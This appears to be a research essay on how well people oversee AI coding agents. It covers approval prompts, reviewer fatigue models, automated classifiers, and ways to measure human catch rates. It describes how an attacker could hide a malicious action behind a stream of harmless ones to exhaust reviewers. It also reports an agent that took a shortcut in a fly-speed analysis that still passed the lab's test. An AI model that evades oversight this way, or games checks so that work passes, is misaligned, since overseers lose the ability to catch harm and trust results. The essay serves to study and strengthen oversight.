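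This evidence is more realistic than the experiment because it comes from people's own projects, but it is much weaker as a comparison of the two ways of checking. Anthropic calculated the harmful share of flagged sessions, and the two modes may not be flagged at the same rate, so the shares could differ even if the real rates of harm were identical. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions, the harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked attempt also triggers a flag, the harmful share is 2.4%.

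Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had warned since March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have approved actions manually where a mistake was most likely to score 7 or more. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions better than the classifier did.

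Under manual approval, commands often ran without a person approving them. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that started a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad. Part of the difference between the modes may therefore come from commands that the classifier checked in auto mode but nobody saw under manual approval.

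A baseline based on actual reviewers should count dangerous commands they never see as misses. If existing rules let through 40% of dangerous commands without asking and people catch 13.6% of the rest, the overall catch rate is about 8%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off, and in those the catch rate is close to zero.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files. The reports can't be used to calculate how often users catch harmful actions, because people don't report the damage they prevented.

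### What developers reject, approve and interrupt

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Evidently they still read some of what the agent shows them. A plan comes at a natural pause, is written in ordinary language, and covers decisions the user has opinions about.

The two rates don't show that people review plans 13 times as well. A user may reject a plan without having spotted a danger, simply to ask for a different approach, and plans probably deserve changes far more often than commands do. The contrast does suggest that users would be more likely to notice a dangerous step in a plan than in the fortieth prompt of an afternoon, though Anthropic didn't test this by planting one in a plan.

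Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 people who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these, 64% said they did so "often" or "very often" for at least one type. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

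Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). However, those who read the line-by-line changes to the code were more careful with several of the riskiest types of action, including destructive commands.

Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more problems and see more prompts.

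These are volunteers' reports of their own habits. The researchers selected the volunteers from 583 submissions after removing many that looked careless or automated. For each type of action, at least 64% of those who answered said they did not often skip close review. If that were true and close review worked, people should catch far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment. Perhaps developers overestimate their own care, or perhaps the testers were less careful than working developers.

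Experienced users may check an agent by interrupting it rather than by approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from before auto mode existed, when approval of each action was the default. New users let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

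Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures could have other causes. Turns may last longer when the agent doesn't stop for approval, which leaves more time for the user to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may differ from the new users in more than experience.

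Most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, the most common, at 32%, was to supply technical context or corrections. In another 17%, people stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but nobody knows how many harmful actions went ahead without an interruption, so the 9% isn't a catch rate.

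An interruption also tends to come after the action has started. This is good enough when the user can undo the result, as with most edits to code. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight that nobody could undo, and someone who was only watching would have to notice each one before it ran.

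## When more requests for approval make oversight worse

Human reviewers' catch rate depends partly on the system under review, because that system determines how many requests they receive. If a coding agent asks for approval before every trivial command, its user has less attention left for a command that deletes a database. Making the agent ask more often can therefore weaken oversight, even though a person reviews more of its actions. Whether it does depends on how quickly reviewers tire and how well the system selects the actions that need approval.

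### A reviewer with limited capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards, programs that decide whether an agent's action runs immediately or waits for a person's approval. One guard sends its reviewer five requests a day and the other sends 500. After hundreds of routine approvals, the second guard's reviewer may approve a harmful action without reading it, even though sending more requests looks safer.

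Turan models this with a formula for the reviewer's reliability:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has judged so far, and r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action at that point. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can judge before they start to tire. The slope is the reliability they lose with each further request, and r_min is the lowest value r(ℓ) can reach.

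With C = 50, a slope of 0.02 and an r_min of 0.2, the reviewer is 100% reliable for the first 50 requests. Reliability then falls to 80% by the 60th request and 20% by the 90th, where it stays.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, with the harmful ones spread evenly among them. A reviewer who sees them all has a reliability of 100% for the first 50, 59% on average for the next 40, and 20% for the last 410, for an overall average of 31%.

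| Requests in the day | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 200 | 48% |
| 500 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 26% |

The reviewer who gets five requests stops every harmful action among them, but the other 495 actions run without review. The overall catch rate is therefore the share of harmful actions that the guard forwards. If that share is above about 31%, the selective guard is safer than the one that forwards everything.

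That is hard when the guard forwards only five actions in 500, because five chosen at random would include, on average, just 1% of the harmful ones. It would be easier if the guard forwarded 50, because a random choice would include 10% and the reviewer would still make no mistakes. If the guard can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones, it should forward everything, since even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops one harmful action in five. More requests therefore make oversight worse only if the guard has some skill in choosing them.

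The threshold also depends heavily on r_min. If reliability never fell below 60%, the reviewer with 500 requests would catch 65% of harmful actions, and a selective guard would have to forward more than 65% of them to do better.

### The simulation

Turan applied the formula to 125 hand-labelled agent actions, of which 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. The guard sent the reviewer every action that scored at or above a cutoff. Turan varied the cutoff and counted how many of the 83 dangerous actions (those not labelled safe) got through, either because the guard let them run or because the tired reviewer missed them.

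| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too little left dangerous actions to a weak guard, while escalating too much wore out the reviewer. When Turan ignored fatigue and weighted a missed block 50 times as heavily as a needless request, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

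The 72% figure is a poor basis for deciding how often a working agent should ask for approval, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous and many were deliberately hard to judge. If only 1% of actions were harmful, a guard with any skill could leave far more of them out of its approval requests. The test also counted some mild actions as dangerous, including ones a careful reviewer might well approve, such as discarding work that nobody had saved to the shared copy.

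An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. In a second simulation, with a capacity of 25, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attack always failed until the stream reached about 100 actions. Beyond that, the attacker's chances rose, so the selective guard only forced the attacker to use more harmless actions.

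Turan acknowledges that the main limitation is the assumed shape of the fatigue curve. Any model in which people get worse with volume and the guard has some skill can give a similar result. The assumed fall, from 100% to 20% over 40 requests, is also far steeper than the declines in most laboratory studies of vigilance. The testers in Anthropic's experiment lost a similar proportion of their catch rate over a session, but they began at about 17%. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17%, sending fewer requests can't raise the catch rate any higher, however well the guard chooses.

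The labels are uncertain too, because one person assigned them. To estimate how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had language models play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers may well disagree about risk, but a score based on language models doesn't measure how much.

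### Deferring to experts who tire

Turan credits the underlying idea to research on "learning to defer", in which a program learns both to make decisions and to recognise which ones to hand to a human expert. The ideal rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the program to get it right. Most methods assume that the expert's chance of being right doesn't change during the day.

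Taken literally, the rule would send every case to the best expert on a team. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits each expert's workload and treats some mistakes as more costly than others. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, this method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The tests did not model analysts getting tired as they reviewed more cases.

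*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) added fatigue to the simulated expert, who improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. Each case the expert handles affects how well they do on the next, so the program has to decide whether giving them a difficult case now is worth having a more tired expert later. This method was more accurate than older ones however the work was divided between expert and program. But the test favoured it, because the simulated experts declined in the way it was designed to handle.

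The program in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) estimates an expert's current reliability from whether recent answers were right, instead of assuming a curve. For one test, the researchers took the pattern of decline from people who had labelled small photographs. They identified nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the two halves of a session. Because the researchers looked for people who declined, the nine don't show how common such a decline is.

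A program like this would be hard to use for approval prompts because it depends on knowing whether the expert's earlier decisions were correct, and a wrong approval may never be discovered.

Tired reviewers may not always approve more. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop at which 197 radiologists wrongly flagged 17% of healthy cases in the early morning and 28% in the late morning, whereas the English screening readers raised fewer false alarms as they went on. A guard based on the assumption that fatigue always leads to approval could be wrong about some of its reviewers.

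### Fewer and better requests

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Reviewers might then tire less, and harmful actions would be less rare among the requests they see, which should weaken the tendency to miss rare targets. If a guard forwards 50 of 500 actions, including four of the five harmful ones, the share of harmful actions in the reviewer's queue rises from 1% to 8%.

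The evidence that people then do better is weak. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, another 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the assistant's overreach, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve each action.

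The rules let little overreach through, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the overreach got through later, when they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who judged every action. Perhaps those who had written rules felt that the assistant was already under control, but Yan's data can't confirm this. Some participants joined late and went straight into the rules group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

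With at most 18 prompts, nobody had time to get very tired, so the experiment doesn't test Turan's model. It does show that making fewer requests is not enough if people approve the wrong ones.

Better information on each request seems more promising, but it takes time to read. Hossain and colleagues' full prompts, which set out the consequences, raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%. They also took twice as long to answer as the short prompts, and people rated them considerably more demanding. A reviewer could answer about 220 short prompts or 108 full ones in an hour.

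If a guard dropped half of the 220 at random, the fuller prompts would stop only 37% of the harm, less than the short ones. The fuller prompts would stop more than the short ones if the half the guard kept contained more than about 59% of the harmful actions, which even a mediocre guard should manage.

The added information also has to be right. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that the program that supplies it detected 89% of 120 violations. In real use, a reviewer would get no useful warning about the violations the program missed.

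The number of requests can also be a misleading measure of the demand on a person's attention when several agents share that person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to determine when agents should ask a human and when they should look for the answer themselves. An agent that can keep working while it waits, and withdraw a question it has since resolved, may do best to ask more often, because many of its questions will never take up the person's time. The paper recommends coordinating all the agents' questions centrally and applying a penalty to each question based on the attention it uses. The paper covers requests for missing information, not approvals, but both draw on the same attention. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene as one way such systems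 can fail.

### Breaks and shared queues

If a break restores the reviewer completely, Turan's formula implies that reviewing the 500 actions in ten sessions of 50, with a break after each, would catch all the harm instead of 31%. Dividing the queue among five people would catch 76% without increasing the total number of reviews.

Real gains would probably be much smaller. Rest restored the performance of Mackworth's observers, but it doesn't undo habituation to a familiar prompt. Zhang and colleagues assume that experts recover overnight but hardly at all within a session. The formula also leaves out the time a reviewer who takes over someone else's queue needs to learn what the agent is doing.

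*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends enforced breaks, task rotation and shifts for high-stakes work. It also suggests choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval. This would rule out the usual arrangement for coding agents, in which the person who approves the command is waiting for its result. The recommendations draw on research into other kinds of automation, so it is unknown how much each would raise the catch rate for agent actions.

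Reviewers could also save effort by checking only a random sample of actions, but this prevents little harm by itself. A perfect reviewer who checks one action in ten stops 10% of the harmful ones, fewer than the exhausted reviewer stops in Turan's example. A sample is more useful as a check on the guard. If a reviewer finds harmful actions among those the guard let through, the guard needs to forward more actions for review.

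### Reviewing plans and finished work

A reviewer could instead approve a plan and let the agent carry it out. Claude Code users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single permission requests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at the researchers' own company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and working out the plan with it. Some then saved time by treating the plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do, or passing tests as proof that the code was right.

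An agent may not carry out its task as planned. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a laboratory that tests agents on biological analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had produced the result.

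Checking everything an agent did can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

A well-chosen cue can make this work much shorter. The laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but it requires someone who knows how flies walk, and it misses some errors. For example, if the agent moved data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label could be one frame out while the plot still looked normal.

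In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of presenting an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, people found errors faster but also became more confident when they were wrong.

Watching the agent work is another option. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. Supervision helped, mainly because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. They seem to have been more willing to stop rather than better at recognizing manipulation, and they became less aware of the manipulative designs. They had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions.

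Checking at intervals may be a reasonable compromise. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points took 13.5% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The saving shows that people could correct mistakes before the agent built on them, but it doesn't show that they caught more mistakes. Actions such as deleting a database or sending an email still need approval beforehand, because the next check would come too late.

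### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Fatigue in Turan's model wears off with rest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents also do slower damage, because people who delegate their work gradually lose the skills they need to check it. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails.

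They blame much of this on how agents are designed. Developers measure success by speed and completed tasks, and show the agent's activity in whatever form the software produces it. Users must then follow a rapid stream of plans and actions while trying to do their own work.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such plans, making careless approval even more likely. Developers can cause this unintentionally by rewarding approval instead of correct action.

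The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a risk, and much of their evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. People who write with a chatbot think less about their essays, but this doesn't show that developers become worse at recognising a destructive command.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Another objection is that better tools would help. They agree, but point out that no interface can give a reviewer enough time or remove a productivity target that rewards quick approval. They therefore want employers to have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Passi and Singh likewise say employers should provide time, training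 and staff for oversight, and the authority to stop an agent.

If skills do decline, the careful-reviewer baseline also changes over time. After two years of approving an agent's work, a developer might review it less well than they would have at the start, even with a short queue and no distractions.

### The best human process for the same cost

These redesigns suggest a third baseline, alongside the careful reviewer and the actual reviewer. It is the best human process that an organisation could run for what it now spends on review. Everything except the cost can change, including which actions reach a person, what the prompt shows and who answers it. Software may choose the requests, but a person still decides whether to approve them.

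Let g be the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer and c the share of those that the reviewer stops. The process then stops a share g × c of all harmful actions. When total reviewing time is fixed, spending more time on each request raises c but reduces the number of requests, which will usually lower g. The best process maximizes g × c without refusing too many harmless actions.

In the invented queue of 1,000 actions with ten harmful ones, suppose the actual reviewer spends five seconds on each action, 83 minutes in all, and catches 15% of the harmful ones. In the same 83 minutes, the reviewer could spend 33 seconds on each of 150 actions. Suppose an automated check picks out the 150 riskiest actions, including nine of the ten harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 76% of those nine, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

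| Process | Reviewing time | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges all 1,000 actions | 83 minutes | 1.5 |
| A person judges the 150 riskiest | 83 minutes | 6.8 |
| The automated check decides alone and catches 80% | None | 8 |
| The check blocks those eight and a person judges 150 doubtful actions, including one more harmful one | 83 minutes | 8.8 |

The automated check stops 6.5 more harmful actions than the current reviewer, but only 1.2 more than the redesigned process. A company that reported only the larger figure would credit the check with much of what better prompts could have achieved. The company should also consider the option in the last row before it removes the person, although that option isn't a human baseline because the check makes most of the decisions.

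The 76% catch rate is probably too high for this queue, because only 6% of the 150 actions are harmful, a far smaller share than in the study. Even at 50%, the redesigned process would stop 4.5 harmful actions, three times as many as the current one.

Comparing policies at equal burden also requires defining the burden. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of how often agents should interrupt users, compares policies both at an equal number of requests and at equal demands on users' attention. An agent can stay within a limit on requests but take up more attention by asking longer questions. For approvals, the burden should also include the time developers spend waiting and the work of building better prompts.

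The main objection to this comparison is that the process may never have been built. An opponent of automation could imagine an ideal process that no company would pay for, and a vendor could choose a weak redesign and call it the best available. Either would have to build the process and test it with real reviewers before its catch rate could count as evidence. For a small team with few harmful actions, that might cost more than the improvement is worth. A vendor whose product sends millions of prompts a day has much less excuse for not testing, because it controls their number and content and can try alternatives on its own users.

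## How to measure a human baseline for oversight

The catch rate of a human process has to be measured with real reviewers, and the design of the test can change the result a great deal. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found that radiologists at a Boston hospital missed 12% of a set of cancers in a study session and 30% of the same cancers in their everyday work. An automated check that missed 20% would look worse than the radiologists if compared with their study session, but better if compared with their everyday work.

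### What published baselines leave out

Developers often claim that an AI model outperforms people on a test. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. It concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between human and AI performance.

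Reports of human baselines often omit even basic facts about how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how well people answer questions about images, examined reports on 101 benchmarks. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

Several recommendations from Wei and colleagues apply to oversight. Researchers should calculate how many participants they need, avoid recruiting a biased sample, and give participants a good reason to try. They should also set time limits that suit the situation they are studying, report the uncertainty in the human score, and disclose any difference between the human and model tests, such as a shortened version for people.

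*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns similar advice into reporting requirements. At a minimum, developers must report how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as internet access. For full credit, they must also report how they motivated participants, how long a typical question took, and any sign that participants weren't trying. The time taken may be especially informative for approval prompts, since an approver with no time limit may still spend only two seconds on a command.

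STREAM also warns that a human baseline will be too low if researchers don't get people's best work, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose motivated experts would score 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a model scores 50%. If bored experts score only 45%, the model will appear to outperform experts. The developer may then add safeguards it doesn't need, which is a fairly safe mistake.

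Low effort from participants is especially dangerous in a test of an automated reviewer, because it makes the machine look safer than it is. Suppose careful people would catch 90% of harmful actions and an automated check catches 80%. If bored participants catch only 60%, the check appears to be 20 points better than careful review when it is actually 10 points worse, and a company may remove people who were doing the job better. The 60% would still be a sound actual-reviewer baseline if the company's own reviewers were equally bored. Researchers therefore need to decide whether they are measuring careful review or actual review before they decide how hard participants should try.

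### Choices that raise or lower the catch rate

More expert reviewers usually catch more because they recognise more kinds of harm. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot study, radiologists with up to ten years' experience caught 72% of the abnormal cases and trainees caught 53%. But more practised reviewers sometimes raise fewer false alarms instead of catching more. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) gave 200 mammograms to 21 radiologists who read them routinely and seven readers who did not. Both groups caught about 85% of the cancers, but the occasional readers wrongly flagged 44% of the healthy women and the routine readers 34%.

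*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes that general comparisons between people and AI use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and give them the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. An oversight test should instead recruit the kind of people who will do the reviewing. It may also need to give the human and AI reviewers different information. For example, Claude Code's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, but a developer can. Hiding the explanations from the developer would test which of the two judges better from the same evidence. But a company choosing between them needs to know which would stop more harm in use, so each should have the information it would normally have.

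More information about an action usually raises the catch rate, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but a clearer display doesn't always help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

More time per item raises the catch rate until reviewers have checked everything they know how to check. The catch rate tends to fall later in the queue because of the vigilance decrement. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study in which the catch rate of baggage screeners with a heavy workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. A higher base rate raises the catch rate by weakening the low-prevalence effect.

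Rewarding reviewers for catching harm raises the catch rate, but if false alarms carry no penalty, reviewers can earn the reward by refusing everything. Pressure to finish quickly lowers the catch rate. Reviewers who know that a test contains harmful actions will look for them and catch more. Reviewers who know only that they are in a test may catch fewer than they would at work, because nothing real is at stake. This may have happened with Anthropic's 1,053 testers.

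### When tests and real work disagree

Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a study session of about three hours, in which half the cases had cancer.

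The radiologists had missed 15 of the cancers at work. In the study session, all six radiologists found seven of those, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The false-alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. The hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the session, so a stricter criterion at work may not fully explain the extra misses. Evans and colleagues attribute them mainly to the rarity of cancer, but the setting changed along with the base rate.

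In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) found that nine radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory, and that their results varied less from one person to another. In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten readers tended to do slightly better on a test than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that extra help in the clinic, such as software that marked suspicious areas, may explain the earlier result.

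Their own result has another possible explanation. Up to half of the cancers in each reader's test were ones that reader had missed before, so a second reading was likely to look better even if the reader's ability and the conditions had not changed. A company that tests reviewers on actions they previously approved by mistake would have the same problem.

Test results can also be a poor guide to how individuals perform in practice. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study in which 27 US radiologists read a test set that included 30 cancers. Radiologists who correctly cleared more healthy women in the test also tended to do so in the clinic, with a correlation of 0.41. For cancer detection, the correlation was −0.18, which is no evidence of a relationship.

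People can perform better or worse at work than in a test, so subtracting a standard amount from a laboratory catch rate does not reliably estimate their catch rate at work. The alternative is to test them while they work.

### Fictitious threats at airports

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was fake. The system records whether the screener caught or missed each fake threat.

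*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 fictitious threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to add a fictitious threat to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their baggage, and screeners caught 79% of these items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's catch rate on fictitious threats, the odds of catching a real item rose by nearly half. The catch rate on fictitious threats therefore measures a relevant skill, but screeners caught a larger share of fictitious threats than of real items.

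One reason may be that some of the images are too easy. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of fictitious threats. Screeners who rated a sample of the images judged 34% to be unrealistic, for example because a weapon passed through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats added to bags and 65% for those added to loose items in a tray. A planted command would be just as easy to spot if it deleted a database when the agent's task was to correct a spelling mistake.

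Planting threats can also make people better at finding them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for the letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of Ts they caught in the original displays. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and mainly helped people find targets of the same kind.

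Planting harmful actions for reviewers to catch can make them better at catching those actions, which is useful for safety but complicates measurement. If a company plants many database deletions for a month, its reviewers may become unusually good at noticing them. The measured catch rate will then be higher than the real rate after the planting stops, though it may remain accurate if the company plants them permanently.

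### A protocol for approval prompts

A company could adapt the airport method by planting harmful commands in real coding sessions. It should also plant harmless commands that look alarming, and have several experts agree beforehand on which commands are harmful. Each planted command must fit the task, and must not run even if a reviewer approves it. Reviewers would consent to occasional planted commands without knowing when to expect them.

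The software should place these commands at random positions, such as the 5th, 50th or 200th request of the day. Reviewers who reach the 200th request may be hastier than the rest, so the company should compare each reviewer's late decisions with their own early ones.

Testing reviewers at two base rates of harm, such as 1% and 5%, would show how much the result depends on their expecting harm. If harm is rarer than 1% in ordinary work, the catch rate there may be lower than in either test.

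The company also needs a careful-review arm, in which reviewers judge a short queue of the same kinds of commands with full information, ample time, no other duties and instructions to look for danger. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend comparing review with ample time against review at the load expected in deployment. If people catch 85% of dangerous commands in the careful arm and 20% in their usual queue, workload, incentives and tools probably cause most of the misses. If they catch only 25% in the careful arm, they may need more training, and a shorter queue won't help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends periodically retesting unaided reviewers, which would reveal whether their skills were declining.

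The automated check should judge exactly the same commands, including the harmless ones.

### How many commands to plant

Suppose a company wants to detect a fall in its reviewers' catch rate from 17% to 5%, the size of the decline among Anthropic's testers. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. For catch rates p₁ and p₂, it needs approximately this many harmful commands in each condition:

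n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false finding and the 0.84 to the 80% power. For 17% and 5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.0475) / 0.0144 ≈ 103.

Smaller differences require many more commands:

| Catch rates to tell apart | Harmful commands per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 |
| 17% and 5% | 103 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 17% and 12% | 774 |

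Three queue positions at two base rates, plus a careful-review arm, make seven conditions. At 103 harmful commands per condition, the company would need 721, fewer than Anthropic used. Most of the review time would go to the harmless actions around those commands. At a base rate of 1%, 103 harmful commands require a queue of 10,300 actions, which takes about 14 hours to review at five seconds per action or 94 hours at 33 seconds.

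The formula assumes that all decisions are independent, but ten decisions by one careless reviewer provide less information than one decision each by ten people. If each person judges m harmful commands and any two decisions by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the company should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten commands per person and a correlation of 0.2, n rises from 103 to about 290. Comparing each person's early and late decisions reduces this increase, because lasting differences between people cancel out.

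A company can measure a team's catch rate much sooner than it can fairly rank the team's members. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictitious threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for the person. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 threats. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day, with one harmful command planted among them, would need 100 working days to see just 100 such commands.

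### False alarms, severity and joint performance

The airport data have no usable false-alarm rate, because the system counted only total rejections and many of those were justified, for example by too much liquid in a bag. Refusals of ordinary agent actions pose a similar problem, since some of those actions may be harmful, so the company needs to plant commands that it knows are harmless. If the automated check refuses more of them than people do, researchers can adjust its threshold until the false-alarm rates match and then compare the catch rates.

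A simple catch rate also gives equal weight to deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database. Suppose a test contains 90 minor commands and 10 severe ones, and the company considers each severe command 50 times as harmful as a minor one.

| | Minor commands caught | Severe commands caught | All commands caught | Harm prevented, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30% | 90% | 36% | 81% |
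| Automated check | 90% | 60% | 87% | 65% |

The check catches more than twice as many commands, but the person prevents more harm. The company should set the weights before it sees the results, since it could otherwise choose weights that favour its product. Ten severe commands are too few for a reliable comparison, so the company should plant more than would normally occur, then adjust the result to reflect how common they are in practice.

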